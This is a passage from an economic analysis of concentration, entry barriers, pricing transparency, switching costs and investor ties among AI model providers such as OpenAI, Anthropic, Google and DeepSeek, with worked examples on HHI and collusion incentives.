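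Other surveys rank the providers differently from Menlo's. In January 2026, Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026), in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, reported that OpenAI received about 56 percent of spending on models at 100 large companies. They work for Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI, so each investor's survey gave first place to a company it had invested in. The two surveys also differ in timing and in whom they asked, and Wang and colleagues left out AI coding start-ups, which buy a lot from Anthropic. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, asked companies which platform they mainly used to build agents, and found OpenAI at 33 percent, Google at 24 and Anthropic at 11. The investors disagree about who leads, but both describe a concentrated market. OpenAI's 56 percent share in the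 Andreessen Horowitz survey would alone add more than 3,100 points to the HHI.

Market shares depend just as much on whether they are measured in spending or in tokens. The software company Vercel runs a gateway that lets customers switch between models. In July 2026, Anthropic received 65.1 percent of the money spent there but handled only 30 percent of the tokens, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic becomes the 'Apple of AI' as it grabs most revenue*. Those shares imply that customers paid Anthropic about 4.4 times as much per token as they paid other providers. Cheap models therefore have a larger share when measured by tokens than by spending. Spending is the better guide to who would profit from collusion, while tokens better show where customers could go if prices rose.

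### Where does the market end?

Suppose, for illustration, that three closed providers have 40, 35 and 25 percent of sales of the most capable models. The HHI is 3,450. Now suppose customers regard open-weight models as good substitutes, so that the three closed providers hold half of a wider market and ten other firms have 5 percent each. The three providers' shares fall to 20, 17.5 and 12.5 percent, and the HHI drops to about 1,113. Defining the market more widely changes its classification from highly concentrated to moderately concentrated, even though no firm has entered or left.

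US agencies often define a market by asking whether one company that controlled every product in the proposed market could profitably raise the price by a small amount, typically 5 percent. If too many customers would leave for products outside it, the proposed market is too narrow. Suppose closed models sell for $10 per unit and cost $4 to run. Raising the price to $10.50 increases the margin from $6 to $6.50, which is profitable only if the company keeps at least 92.3 percent of its sales. If more than 7.7 percent would move to open-weight models, those models belong in the market. If the running cost were $8, the company could lose up to 20 percent of its sales before the increase became unprofitable. The lower the running cost, the less switching it takes to widen the market. But a high margin can also mean that few customers would switch, so an authority would need evidence of what customers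 actually do.

Some customers do switch. Mint's *The AI price war is heating up* describes companies that realised they didn't need the most advanced models for most tasks and moved some work to cheap Chinese ones. Among American companies that use OpenRouter, the share of tokens going to Chinese models rose from under 10 percent in early 2025 to about 58 percent in July 2026, according to 华尔街见闻's *接近六成，三倍于年初！美企对中国模型使用量激增*. But OpenRouter attracts people who want to compare models, so its customers are probably unusually willing to switch. In Menlo's wider sample, open-weight models accounted for 19 percent of usage and 4 percent of spending.

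The figures suggest there are at least two markets. Closed providers face many rivals for routine work, such as sorting emails or summarising documents. For the hardest work, such as long programming tasks, customers pay a few companies several times as much, which suggests they don't see the cheaper models as close substitutes. Collusion is a more realistic worry in the market for the hardest work, because an open-weight model a few months behind the best may not be good enough.

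Open-weight models raise another difficulty, because companies other than the developer can sell them. DonanımHaber's *Yapay zekâ pazarında Çin rüzgarı sürüyor* reports that more than 40 firms offered DeepSeek's most popular model on OpenRouter. If 40 firms split DeepSeek's 24.5 percent of requests equally, each would have about 0.6 percent, and the HHI for the whole marketplace would fall from about 1,500 to about 900. DeepSeek's share has grown since October. OhmyNews' *중국 AI기업들, 미국 GPU로부터 독립하는 4가지 방식* reports that in one week in November, DeepSeek's models handled 53.5 percent of the tokens that went through OpenRouter's ten most used models. That share shows how popular the models are, but it is weaker evidence that DeepSeek could raise the price, since customers could buy the same model from another host.

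### The case that the market will concentrate

Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, explain why a few firms might come to dominate the market. Training a model costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion, so the training cost per user falls as a provider gains users. The same model can also edit text, write software and answer medical questions, so a provider can enter new lines of business cheaply. Large firms can also get the inputs more easily. Chips are scarce, and technology companies own much of the data that isn't public. Skilled researchers want to work where computing power is plentiful, so a newcomer has to pay more to hire them.

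As training becomes more expensive, a market of a given size has room for fewer firms. In the report's earlier example, buyers want 100 − 10P units at price P, and each unit costs $2 to supply. If n firms choose how much to produce without colluding, each earns $640/(n + 1)² per period before paying for training. Three firms just break even if training costs each of them $40 per period, but only one can if it costs $160. If the number of buyers also quadruples, there is room for three again. Korinek and Vipra did not know whether training costs or the market would grow faster.

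They also worry that the market could tip towards one firm, as search and social media did. A provider with more users collects more data, which may improve its model and attract yet more users, and people tend to stay with a product they know. They think ordinary network effects are weaker here than in social media, because a ChatGPT user gains little when somebody else joins. They worry more about another feedback loop, in which a company with the best model uses it to speed up its own research, which may help it build a still better model before its rivals do.

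Their other concern is vertical integration, in which one company operates at several stages of production. Google, for example, designs its own AI chips, trains Gemini and adds it to Gmail and Google Docs. Such a company could deny rivals computing power or steer its existing customers towards its own model. It could also charge less, since it would not pay another firm's markup.

### The case that it will not

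In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, an essay in the Minnesota Law Review, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that the view of AI as a natural monopoly is out of date. A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two. They accept that training a model is expensive and each use is cheap, but argue that the cost of training has to be judged relative to the size of the market. On their rough figures, a provider could spend $1 billion on training and $5 billion on answering requests, and take in more than $10 billion.

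Their main argument is that a fast follower can offer a model nearly as good as the leader's for much less money. A model's error falls only slowly as its developer spends more on computing, following a power law. With an exponent of 0.05, close to early estimates for language models, a model trained with a tenth of the computing power has an error only about 12 percent higher. The cost of reaching a given level of performance also halves every eight months, according to an estimate they cite. OpenAI spent over $100 million on GPT-4, released in March 2023. DeepSeek reported training a better model, V3, for just over $5 million in late 2024.

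DeepSeek's cost was about a third of what the general trend predicts. If costs halve every eight months, matching GPT-4 would have cost about $16 million by then. At the same rate, matching a model six months later would cost only about 40 percent less, which would still be expensive. Critics also object that DeepSeek's figure excludes the research before the final training run. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's figure leaves out such costs too, and that others can now copy DeepSeek's method.

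A small difference in error can also matter more to customers than the power law suggests. Suppose an AI agent must complete 100 steps without a mistake. If it gets each step right 99 percent of the time, it finishes about 37 percent of its tasks. At 98 percent, it finishes about 13 percent. A customer might reasonably pay much more for the better model, even though the two score almost the same on a test of single steps.

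Goldstein and Salib also doubt that user data will protect the leaders. Developers increasingly improve models through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems in a virtual environment and learns from the attempts that succeed. The quality of those environments matters more than the number of chatbot users. This is a good answer to the worry about data, but it does not address the worry about integrated companies such as Google, because Goldstein and Salib deliberately leave out the markets for chips and cloud computing.

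### What has happened since

The leading provider of frontier models has changed, but the market remains concentrated. At the end of 2023, OpenAI's models, sold by OpenAI and Microsoft, accounted for 69 percent of spending on generative AI, according to figures cited by Korinek and Vipra. Menlo Ventures (2025) estimated that OpenAI's share of enterprise usage fell from 50 percent at the end of 2023 to 25 percent by mid-2025, behind Anthropic's 32 percent. By September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI together accounted for 86 percent of enterprise API spending.

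Fast followers have won a lot of usage but little revenue. Between September 2025 and September 2026, open-weight models' share of tokens used by American enterprises rose from 11 to 19 percent, while their share of spending fell from 6 to 4 percent, according to 岳. Goldstein and Salib correctly predicted that followers would make year-old abilities cheap, but so far customers have kept paying a large premium for the latest ones.

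The market has grown fast enough to pay for several expensive training programmes. Menlo Ventures estimates that enterprise spending on AI rose 5.4-fold in a year, to an annual rate of $177 billion. Korinek and Vipra cite a roughly threefold annual increase in spending on computing for frontier models. The two rates cover different periods, but they suggest that demand has at least kept up with that spending. Menlo calculates that each dollar spent on developing models brings in $1.70, including money that goes to app makers and other companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google received about $123 billion of the $177 billion, while the industry spent about $103 billion on developing models. The three also earn money from consumers, but they have to pay to answer every request. These figures do not show that the market could support many more firms at the frontier.

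The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, reached a similarly mixed conclusion in June 2026. Its *Artificial Intelligence markets* describes the market for models as "highly oligopolistic", but finds that firms keep displacing one another at the top. It counts 9 developers of language models in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026. It also finds that the number of developers offering the best performance available at some price rose from two to eight over three years. Most stayed in that group for only a few months.

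This group includes more than the makers of frontier models, because a cheap model of moderate ability qualifies if no better model is as cheap. The OECD's count is therefore good evidence of competition across the whole range of models, but weaker evidence about competition among the most capable ones. The OECD also expects the risks to grow, because a small number of firms control chips, cloud computing and access to customers.

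### The barriers, one by one

Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate of $130 million for the computing used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023. If spending had continued to triple each year, the computing for a comparable frontier model would cost nearly $4 billion in 2026. This is only an extrapolation, but fundraising by DeepSeek, the best-known low-cost follower, suggests that the barrier to entry is high. The company took no outside investment until June 2026, then raised about 150 billion yuan (more than $20 billion) by October. OhmyNews reports that much of the money will pay for data centres. A company may be able to catch up once on a small budget, but serving customers and keeping pace with the leaders seem to require far more money.

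Money alone does not secure chips and power. Nvidia had about 90 percent of the market for AI chips in 2023, and three companies had 74 percent of cloud computing, according to figures the OECD cites. The five largest American technology companies were expected to invest $660 billion in 2026, up from $400 billion in 2025. DeepSeek had so little spare capacity in November 2026 that it limited free use to serve paying customers. Incumbents can run short too. Mint reports that demand for Anthropic's coding tool caused frequent outages in the spring of 2026. Such shortages give rivals with spare chips a chance to win customers.

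Companies that already sell other products have an advantage in distributing AI models. Gemini's share of browser visits rose from 13.6 percent in October 2025 to 25 percent in September 2026, and Infobae attributes much of this to Google's other products. Wang and colleagues found that 65 percent of surveyed companies preferred to buy AI from an established supplier when they could, partly because it fitted the systems they already had. Yet Google's share of enterprise API spending fell from 21 to 9 percent over roughly the same period. Existing products can introduce ordinary users to a chatbot, but developers choose an API largely for how well the model does their work.

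OpenAI's ChatGPT has always had by far the most users, but Anthropic still overtook OpenAI in Menlo's estimates of enterprise sales. Data from everyday conversations may still help a provider improve a consumer product, but it has not been enough to protect a lead in programming, where customers spend the most.

Reputation is harder to measure. About 80 percent of the companies that Wang and colleagues surveyed were comfortable using a model directly from its developer, up from about 40 percent in March 2024. Established providers have presumably gained most from this trust, though any provider with a good reputation also risks losing it. Companies that handle medical or financial records may be slow to trust a newcomer.

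*Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) presents a mathematical model of how public pressure for safety can help newcomers enter the market. Each company trains its AI model on a mix of two kinds of data, one that moves the model towards what users want and one that moves it towards safe behaviour. The public punishes an established company if its model strays too far from the safe target, but is more lenient with a newcomer. An established company therefore has to sacrifice some performance however much data it has, and a newcomer needs only enough data to match that reduced performance.

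For example, suppose the squared distance between the safe target and the performance target is 1, and the established company may stray from the safe target by a squared distance of at most 0.81. With unlimited data, it can go nine tenths of the way to the performance target, which leaves a performance error of (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01. If a newcomer under no safety pressure has an error of 1/√n after training on n data points, it needs 10,000 data points to match the established company. If the public lowers the limit to 0.64, the established company's error rises to 0.04, and the newcomer needs only 625.

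The result depends on the two targets being in conflict. Where customers want safe behaviour for its own sake, as a bank might, the newcomer's freedom helps it much less. There are signs of a conflict in some uses. Mint reports that some of Anthropic's customers balked at the guardrails on its Fable 5 model in June 2026. In the model, outsiders would find it easier to enter if established providers all became more cautious together.

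Compliance costs could work in a similar way, because some laws fall mainly on large developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to those that also have annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates' revenue. A start-up can therefore reach the frontier before the full duties apply, while a new project inside a large technology company cannot. The EU's AI Act has no such exemption. It presumes that a model poses a systemic risk once its training exceeds 10²⁵ operations, and the developer must then test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. These duties take staff and time, but their cost is probably small next to a training budget of billions. The cost would matter more to a follower that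 really could build a competitive model for a few million dollars.

### Ways in

The cheapest way to enter the market is to host another developer's open-weight model and sell access to it. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. If closed providers colluded on price, customers who could tolerate that delay would have an alternative. But hosts depend on developers to keep publishing new models. If developers stopped, hosts could keep selling the old models indefinitely, though these would fall further behind the frontier.

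A company building its own model can save money through distillation, which means training the model on the outputs of a stronger one. This copies part of the stronger model's ability without repeating all the work that produced it. Distillation requires access to the stronger model, so a provider can obstruct it by restricting who may use its best system. The OECD lists such selective access among the risks to competition. Distillation also works better for catching up than for taking the lead, since the outputs come from an existing model.

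Rich backers can fund a newcomer's entry. Korinek and Vipra report that Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023 and that its Grok-2 model ranked among the top three in a public comparison 17 months later. Alibaba can fund its Qwen models from its other businesses. It says it is already training the next generation on chips from its own subsidiary, but it hasn't disclosed the scale. Governments help indirectly by subsidising chip production. Korinek and Vipra cite more than $50 billion from the United States, €43 billion in the EU and a Chinese state fund of $47.5 billion. Backers with aims other than profit may tolerate losses for longer, which makes them difficult partners in a cartel.

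### Which entrants are mavericks?

DeepSeek is the obvious candidate for a successful newcomer. In October 2026 it charged as little as 15 cents per million input tokens, compared with $2 for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and $4 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to Dong-A Ilbo. American companies responded with cheaper models. This suggests that they see DeepSeek as a competitor, although falling costs could also explain some of the lower prices.

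A company that charges low prices is not necessarily a maverick in the economic sense, because its incentives could change. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported in *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* that DeepSeek raised its API prices significantly in mid-August. DeepSeek is also short of chips, so it would struggle to serve many new customers if American providers raised their prices. As it spends its investors' billions on data centres, it will have more reason to care about its margins.

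DeepSeek's open-weight models disrupt the market more than its own prices do, because it cannot take back weights it has published and dozens of hosts compete to sell access to them. Zhipu and Xiaomi have also released popular open-weight models. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi, received 61 percent of what American enterprises spent on open-weight models, according to 岳. To keep prices high across the whole market, the established providers would need many companies in at least two countries to cooperate. They would need far less cooperation to keep prices high for work that only the best models can do.

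Among closed providers, Anthropic disrupted the market by taking enterprise customers from OpenAI with a better coding tool, even though it charged more. xAI entered even faster, but Grok had only 2.3 percent of chatbot visits in September 2026, too small a share to constrain the other providers on its own.

### Losing the lead and losing customers

Epoch combines the results of many tests into an index of model capability. The top model on the index changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, or about once every seven weeks. In some cases a provider may have overtaken its own earlier model, so one company may have displaced another less often than that. Even so, no provider has been able to count on having the best model for long.

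Customers can be slow to change models. Wang and colleagues found that many of OpenAI's customers still used older models because these worked well enough, and that switching costs were rising. A company that changes models has to test its software again. But 81 percent of the companies in the survey used or were testing at least three families of models. Using several providers at once, or multi-homing, lets a customer move some of its work without closing an account. A few large customers doing this can shift a lot of revenue, because the top 1 percent of business customers account for 80 percent of enterprise revenue at both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to data in PYMNTS's *OpenAI and Anthropic Get 80% of Revenue From 1% of Customers*.

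A provider can also lose market share while its business grows. ChatGPT's share of browser visits fell from 71.8 to 56.4 percent in eleven months, but its visits rose from 5.7 billion in January 2026 to 5.9 billion in September. Google's share of API spending fell by more than half in a year, but if total API spending grew as fast as the rest of the enterprise market, Google's API revenue more than doubled.

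How quickly firms lose customers affects whether they can collude. With a δ of 0.97 per quarter, three firms could collude unless each expected to lose more than about 31 percent of its position in a quarter. Seventeen changes of leader in 28 months would imply losses well above that limit if the old leader lost its customers each time. But OpenAI lost about 11 percent of its share of enterprise usage per quarter as that share halved over 18 months, and Google's steeper fall was about 19 percent per quarter. Both rates are below the limit for three firms, and growth in the market makes the remaining share more valuable. Google's rate is slightly above the limit of 18 percent for five firms.

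## Are the models alike enough, and their prices visible enough, to coordinate?

Similar products make it easier for rivals to settle on a price and to see when one of them drops below it, but they also let a company that undercuts the others win more customers. Which effect matters more depends partly on how many of a deal's terms appear on the price list.

### What the price lists have in common

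The three largest American providers all charge per million tokens, with one rate for input (the text a customer sends) and a higher one for output (the text the model writes). They also offer caching, which stores a long prompt so that the customer pays less to reuse it. The table draws on autumn 2026 price lists from OpenAI, Anthropic (*Pricing*) and Google Cloud (*Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*). The prices of the newest models come from TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

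| Term | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dearest general model, per million input / output tokens | $8 / $40 | $8 / $40 | $4 / $20, half that until 30 November |
| Output price relative to input, main current models | 5 times | 5 times | 5 times |
| Requests that can wait (batch) | Half price | Half price | Half price |
| Storing a prompt, relative to input price | 1.25 times | 1.25 times for five minutes | 1.25 times for some models, from January 2027 |
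| Re-reading a stored prompt, relative to input price | 10% for GPT-6 | 2.5% to 10% | 5% for Gemini 4 |
| Processing in a chosen region | 10% extra | 10% extra | 10% extra |
| 1,000 web searches | $10 | $10 | $14, after 5,000 free |

Two of the three companies only recently began charging five times as much for output as for input. *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at $5 for input and $30 for output in June, a ratio of six. Google still charged six times as much for output on its older Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anthropic already used a ratio of five for Claude Opus 4.

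Cost explains part of this. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that a model reads a prompt in one pass but writes its answer one token at a time. Yet they found a median ratio of output price to input price of three across the models they studied, and costs alone are unlikely to have led three companies with different models and chips to the same whole number. The companies probably copied one another, which requires no agreement. A shared ratio helps both customers and rivals, who can compare two models by looking at one price for each instead of two.

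Prices often match too. In October, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both cost $10 and $50. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 at $8 and $40 on 9 November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra at the same prices eight days later. Firms that respond this quickly could also quickly punish a rival for undercutting a collusive price. But a competing firm would also match a rival's cut to keep its customers, so the episode shows that the two companies can see each other's prices but is weak evidence about whether they collude.

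A rival seldom needs to check more than one price list to learn what a closed model costs. Demirer and colleagues found that closed models cost almost the same wherever customers bought them, which they attributed to contracts between the developers and the cloud companies. List prices for closed models also rarely changed, moving in only 0.9 percent of weeks when weighted by usage, compared with 10.5 percent for open-weight models. The closed-model rate implies a little over a one-in-three chance of a price change in a year. These data end in 2025, and closed prices moved more in 2026, when OpenAI cut the price of its small GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80 percent within five weeks of announcing it.

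Providers have also made their models easier to connect and compare. Many companies accept requests in the format OpenAI designed. For example, the reseller CometAPI's sample code in *GPT-6 Astra Price* (Maren, 2026) uses OpenAI's own software library and changes only the web address and the customer's key. In 2024, Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect models to databases and other tools, and OpenAI and Google adopted it the next year. Anthropic and Google both cite the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index as a measure of quality, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. The index combines several tests into one score, which providers can use to judge roughly whether a rival's low price reflects a weaker model.

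### Round subscription prices and hidden limits

People who cannot talk to one another often coordinate on whatever stands out, such as a round price. Economists call this a focal point. OpenAI began selling ChatGPT Plus at $20 a month in February 2023, and Anthropic chose the same price for Claude Pro later that year. Both still charged $20 in November 2026. Both also had plans at $100 and $200, and OpenAI had another at $500, according to ID.nl's *Zowel ChatGPT als Claude passen gebruikslimieten voor duurdere abonnementen aan* and Libnanews' *Costs of AI* (2026). Google's plans ran from $7.99 to $99.99, according to CloudZero (2026), which sells software for managing cloud costs.

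However, a subscription buys a limited amount of use, and that limit is a hidden part of the price. If a $20 plan covers 100 tasks a month, each task costs 20 cents. If the provider cuts the limit to 50 tasks, each one costs 40 cents, though the customer still pays $20.

In November, OpenAI merged the separate allowances for ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, and revised how it counted use, so customers could reach their limit up to 40 percent faster, according to TechRadar's *‘I’m already down 25% in seven minutes!’*. If each task now uses 1.4 times as much of the allowance, the change affects heavy users like an increase in the old plan's price from $20 to $28, but doesn't affect users who never reach the limit.

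Changes to the more expensive plans were larger. ID.nl reports that OpenAI planned to halve the limits on its Pro plans, then doubled them after heavy criticism. For someone who used the whole allowance of the $200 plan, halving the limits would have been like raising the price to $400, and doubling them was like cutting it to $100. Anthropic changed its own limits in the same days. It removed the five-hour cap for verified subscribers to its $200 plan but left the weekly allowance alone, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026). Saini's *Anthropic raises Claude Code weekly limits by 25% for paid plans* (2026) reported that Anthropic had already raised the weekly limits for its coding tool by 25 percent in September, which lowers the cost of each unit of work by a fifth for customers who use the full allowance.

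Rivals can buy a subscription and test its limits, and annoyed customers post measurements online. But how much of a limit a task uses depends on the model, the length of the conversation and the files involved, so one test shows little. Two providers could both charge $20 for years while competing hard over what the $20 buys. They could also both tighten their limits, and customers would struggle to recognise this as a price rise.

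### What a price per token leaves out

Two models with the same price per token can cost very different amounts to use. One may split the same document into more tokens, as Libnanews notes, or need more tokens to finish the job. OpenAI estimated that tasks in a test of professional work cost only 5 percent as much on GPT-6.2 Astra as on Fable 5.2, according to the Russian edition of *Inc.*, even though the two have the same list prices. OpenAI's estimate for its own model may be biased, but even a much smaller gap would matter more to a customer than a 10 percent discount.

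Public price lists show some of the differences between providers. For long prompts, OpenAI doubled the input price of GPT-6 Astra and raised the output price by half, while Anthropic charged its normal rates. Google let developers use some models free but could use what they sent to improve its products, which it did not do with paying customers' text. That data is part of what Google gets in return for free access, and a rival would find it hard to estimate its value.

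Quality also varies by task. Demirer and colleagues found that no model led in every category of work on OpenRouter. Google's models led in just over half the categories, while programmers preferred Anthropic's until xAI released a popular coding model. TecAdmin reports that in Anthropic's own tests, Fable 5.2 beat the company's Opus 5.5 on almost everything but lost to Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on an automation test.

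Terms in private contracts are the hardest to see. Anthropic negotiates volume discounts "on a case-by-case basis", and OpenAI bills enterprise customers "subject to any discounts in your agreement". When a company buys Claude through Amazon's marketplace, each unit on its bill costs one cent regardless of any negotiated discount, because Anthropic applies the discount by counting fewer units. The few large customers that provide most of the enterprise revenue at both companies are the most likely to get a discount, so the public price may apply to only a minority of business spending.

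Hidden discounts would make a collusive price hard to police, because a provider that loses a contract cannot easily tell why. Suppose a provider loses a large customer in 30 percent of quarters when no rival is secretly discounting, because a rival has released a better model, and in 60 percent of quarters when a rival is secretly discounting. If the provider initially put the chance of secret discounting at one in five, losing a customer should raise its estimate only to one in three. If it started a price war after every such loss, two out of three of those wars would be a response to discounting that had not happened.

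### How readily customers switch

If customers rarely switched providers, a cheater would gain little. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) used data from OpenRouter to study new model releases and found that some new models mainly took work from existing ones, while others mainly attracted new use. Demirer and colleagues extended the study and added data on companies that buy models through Microsoft's Azure cloud. New versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet mostly replaced older versions of Sonnet and had little effect on other companies' models. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 became popular without an immediate drop in the use of rival models.

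Survey evidence also suggests that companies rarely change provider. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise*, a 2026 paper on businesses that use several providers, cites a survey in which only 11 percent of enterprise teams had changed provider in the past year, while 66 percent had upgraded to a newer model from a provider they already used. Yet Anthropic's share of enterprise spending rose from 12 percent in 2023 to 40 percent in 2025. Shares can shift this much with little switching because the market has grown so fast. Suppose a provider has half of a $100 million market that grows to $540 million in a year. If it keeps all its old business and wins 30 percent of the new spending, its revenue rises from $50 million to $182 million, but its share falls to 34 percent.

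Growth of this kind makes cheating on a collusive price harder to notice. A cheater would mostly win new projects, so its rivals would grow more slowly without losing existing contracts.

Many companies evidently try several models but rely on one. Most companies in Wang and colleagues' survey used or were testing several families of models. Demirer and colleagues found that the share of firms using more than one model rose from about 25 to 50 percent between mid-2023 and mid-2025, but most of those firms sent over 90 percent of their work to a single model. Their data come from Azure, where only OpenAI's models were widely used at the time, so some of these firms may have used two models from the same provider. Multi-homing between providers would then be rarer still.

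Demirer and colleagues also estimated how strongly customers respond to price. Their preferred estimate is an elasticity just above one, meaning a 10 percent price cut raises the number of tokens sold by slightly more than 10 percent. Suppose a provider sells 100 units at $10 each, with a running cost of $4 per unit. With an elasticity of 1.1, cutting the price to $9 raises sales to about 112 units but lowers profit from $600 to about $560, even if no rival retaliates. The estimate is preliminary. It compares different sellers of the same model from day to day, so it misses customers who take months to switch and doesn't directly measure switching between models such as Claude and GPT.

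### What makes switching easier or harder

Routing services make it easier to switch between models. A company that connects its software to OpenRouter can reach hundreds of models through one interface, let the service choose a seller by price or speed, and name a backup if the first choice fails. OpenRouter charges a 5.5 percent fee when customers buy credit, but routing can save much more than that by sending easy requests to cheap models. The RouteLLM system, which *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* describes, cut costs by 85 percent on one standard test and 45 percent on another.

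Such services also make the market more transparent to the sellers. OpenRouter publishes each model's price, speed, reliability and token use, as well as its 20 largest users among those it tracks. Colluding firms would want this sort of information about one another. But OpenRouter's customers are disproportionately start-ups and app developers, so sellers can learn little about large enterprise contracts from its data.

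Agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, are harder to move to another provider. At October's prices, if an agent had collected 100,000 tokens of notes and files, Fable 5.1 could re-read them from storage for 2.5 cents at each step. Sending them afresh to GPT-6 Astra cost $1, forty times as much. This discourages a customer from switching in the middle of a task but not between tasks. Other switching costs last beyond a single task. Fable 5.2 rejects some settings that developers use with other models, according to TecAdmin, so a company may have to rewrite its software to switch. The OECD expects that as agents become part of companies' IT systems, security concerns could raise switching costs further and favour firms that sell models and security products together.

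Individuals often find it hard to switch chatbots because their current one already holds information about them. ChatGPT users who complained about the new limits also mentioned the trouble of moving their project files and custom instructions. TechRadar notes that Claude and Gemini have import features that reduce this trouble. Providers have a reason to build such tools when they are competing for one another's customers, but a group of providers that wanted less competition could neglect them.

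### Differences between the providers

The companies would differ even if their products were identical. Google has its own chips, and both Google and Meta have large businesses outside AI that their models can support. Any profit a model adds to those businesses works like a lower cost of providing the model.

In the earlier market, buyers want 100 − 10P units and each unit costs $2 to supply. If two firms share that market at $6, and one of them also earns $1 on other products for every unit it sells, that firm's cost is in effect $1 and it makes $100 per period. It could earn $202.50 once by undercutting at $5.50, its most profitable price, and would still make about $80 per period in the price war that followed. It will therefore keep to the collusive price only if δ is at least 0.84, compared with 0.5 for two equal firms.

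Outsiders don't know the providers' real costs, but Google's prices fit this pattern. Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis index in November. Gemini's normal price was half of Fable's, and a 50 percent rebate lowered it to a quarter. Google set an end date for the rebate, so it may just be buying market share for a while.

The companies also differ in how long they can wait for profits. Google can pay for its models from its other businesses, while OpenAI and Anthropic have relied heavily on outside investors. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in November, and a company about to list may cut prices to show growth or keep them high to show a margin.

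Differences in revenue don't always make collusion harder. OpenAI has far more chatbot users, while Anthropic leads in Menlo's estimates of enterprise API spending. Each could therefore retaliate in the market where the other has more to lose, and competing in several markets helps firms collude when they can retaliate this way.

### Cheap models and frontier models

Prices of the cheaper models are easy to see and close together. GPT-6 Luna cost 10 cents per million input tokens, as did Muse Ember, which Meta released in November. But this similarity and transparency help customers more than would-be colluders, because there are many sellers and routing software can move simple work to a cheaper one. OpenAI, for example, cut Luna's price by 80 percent. Woolf points out that without the cut, Luna would have lost to a DeepSeek model on OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost.

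Demirer and colleagues found large price differences even between companies hosting the same open-weight model, with faster service tending to cost more. To collude, dozens of hosts would have to agree on prices that allow for these differences and then stick to them, which seems very unlikely.

Coordination is more plausible at the frontier, where there are few sellers, OpenAI and Anthropic have the same list prices for their top models, and most customers don't switch providers. The two companies could keep those list prices high without discussing them. Keeping prices high for large customers would be much harder, because discounts are private and the models differ in quality and in how many tokens they need. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 62 on the Artificial Analysis index and Fable 5.2 about 65, so customers who pay the same price don't get the same value. Google's lower prices also put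 pressure on both companies. If tacit collusion took hold, it would probably cost small businesses the most, since they pay the list price and have little power to negotiate.

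## How are the providers tied together by investors, suppliers, directors and staff?

Google undercuts Anthropic on price but owns about a seventh of the company. Amazon and the chip company Nvidia have each invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Such ties can give a company a reason to compete less hard, or a way to learn about a rival's plans.

### Who owns what

Anthropic had to disclose its largest shareholders when it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Amazon would own 14.7 percent after the sale and Google 13.7 percent, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. Neither company's shares in Anthropic carry votes. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI fell from about 27 percent in October 2025 to 24 percent in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026).

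OpenAI announced in February 2026 that Nvidia would invest $30 billion and Amazon $15 billion, with another $35 billion from Amazon if certain conditions are met. OpenAI was valued at $852 billion the next month. At that valuation, Nvidia's investment would buy about 3.5 percent of the company. Amazon's would buy about 1.8 percent at first, and 5.9 percent if it invests the full $50 billion.

The table separates shares from contracts for computing power, because the two affect incentives differently. Anthropic's commitments come from thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's prospectus, and Nvidia's guarantee from Mint's *Will Nvidia cut AI startup funding after Jensen Huang’s exit?*

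| Investor and provider | Shares | Contracts and guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft in OpenAI | 24% (September 2026) | OpenAI committed another $250 billion to Microsoft's cloud (October 2025) |
| Amazon in OpenAI | 1.8% to 5.9% (estimate, early 2026) | OpenAI signed a new cloud agreement with Amazon (third quarter of 2026) |
| Nvidia in OpenAI | About 3.5% (estimate, early 2026) | Nvidia backs $105 billion of a planned OpenAI data centre (October 2026) |
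| Amazon in Anthropic | 14.7%, no votes (November 2026) | Anthropic owes $110 billion for cloud computing (autumn 2026) |
| Google in Anthropic | 13.7%, no votes (November 2026) | Anthropic owes $111 billion for cloud computing (autumn 2026) |
| Microsoft in Anthropic | Undisclosed (November 2026) | Anthropic owes $31 billion for cloud computing (autumn 2026) |
| Nvidia in Anthropic | Undisclosed (November 2026) | Anthropic rents up to $86 billion of Nvidia chips from two other companies (autumn 2026) |

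Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* reports that Anthropic disclosed only Amazon and Google as significant shareholders, so Microsoft and Nvidia probably each own less than 5 percent. Both joined a $26 billion private share sale alongside the public offering, and Nvidia agreed to buy $10 billion of the shares, according to Clubic's *Google et Amazon vont détenir près d'un tiers d'Anthropic*.

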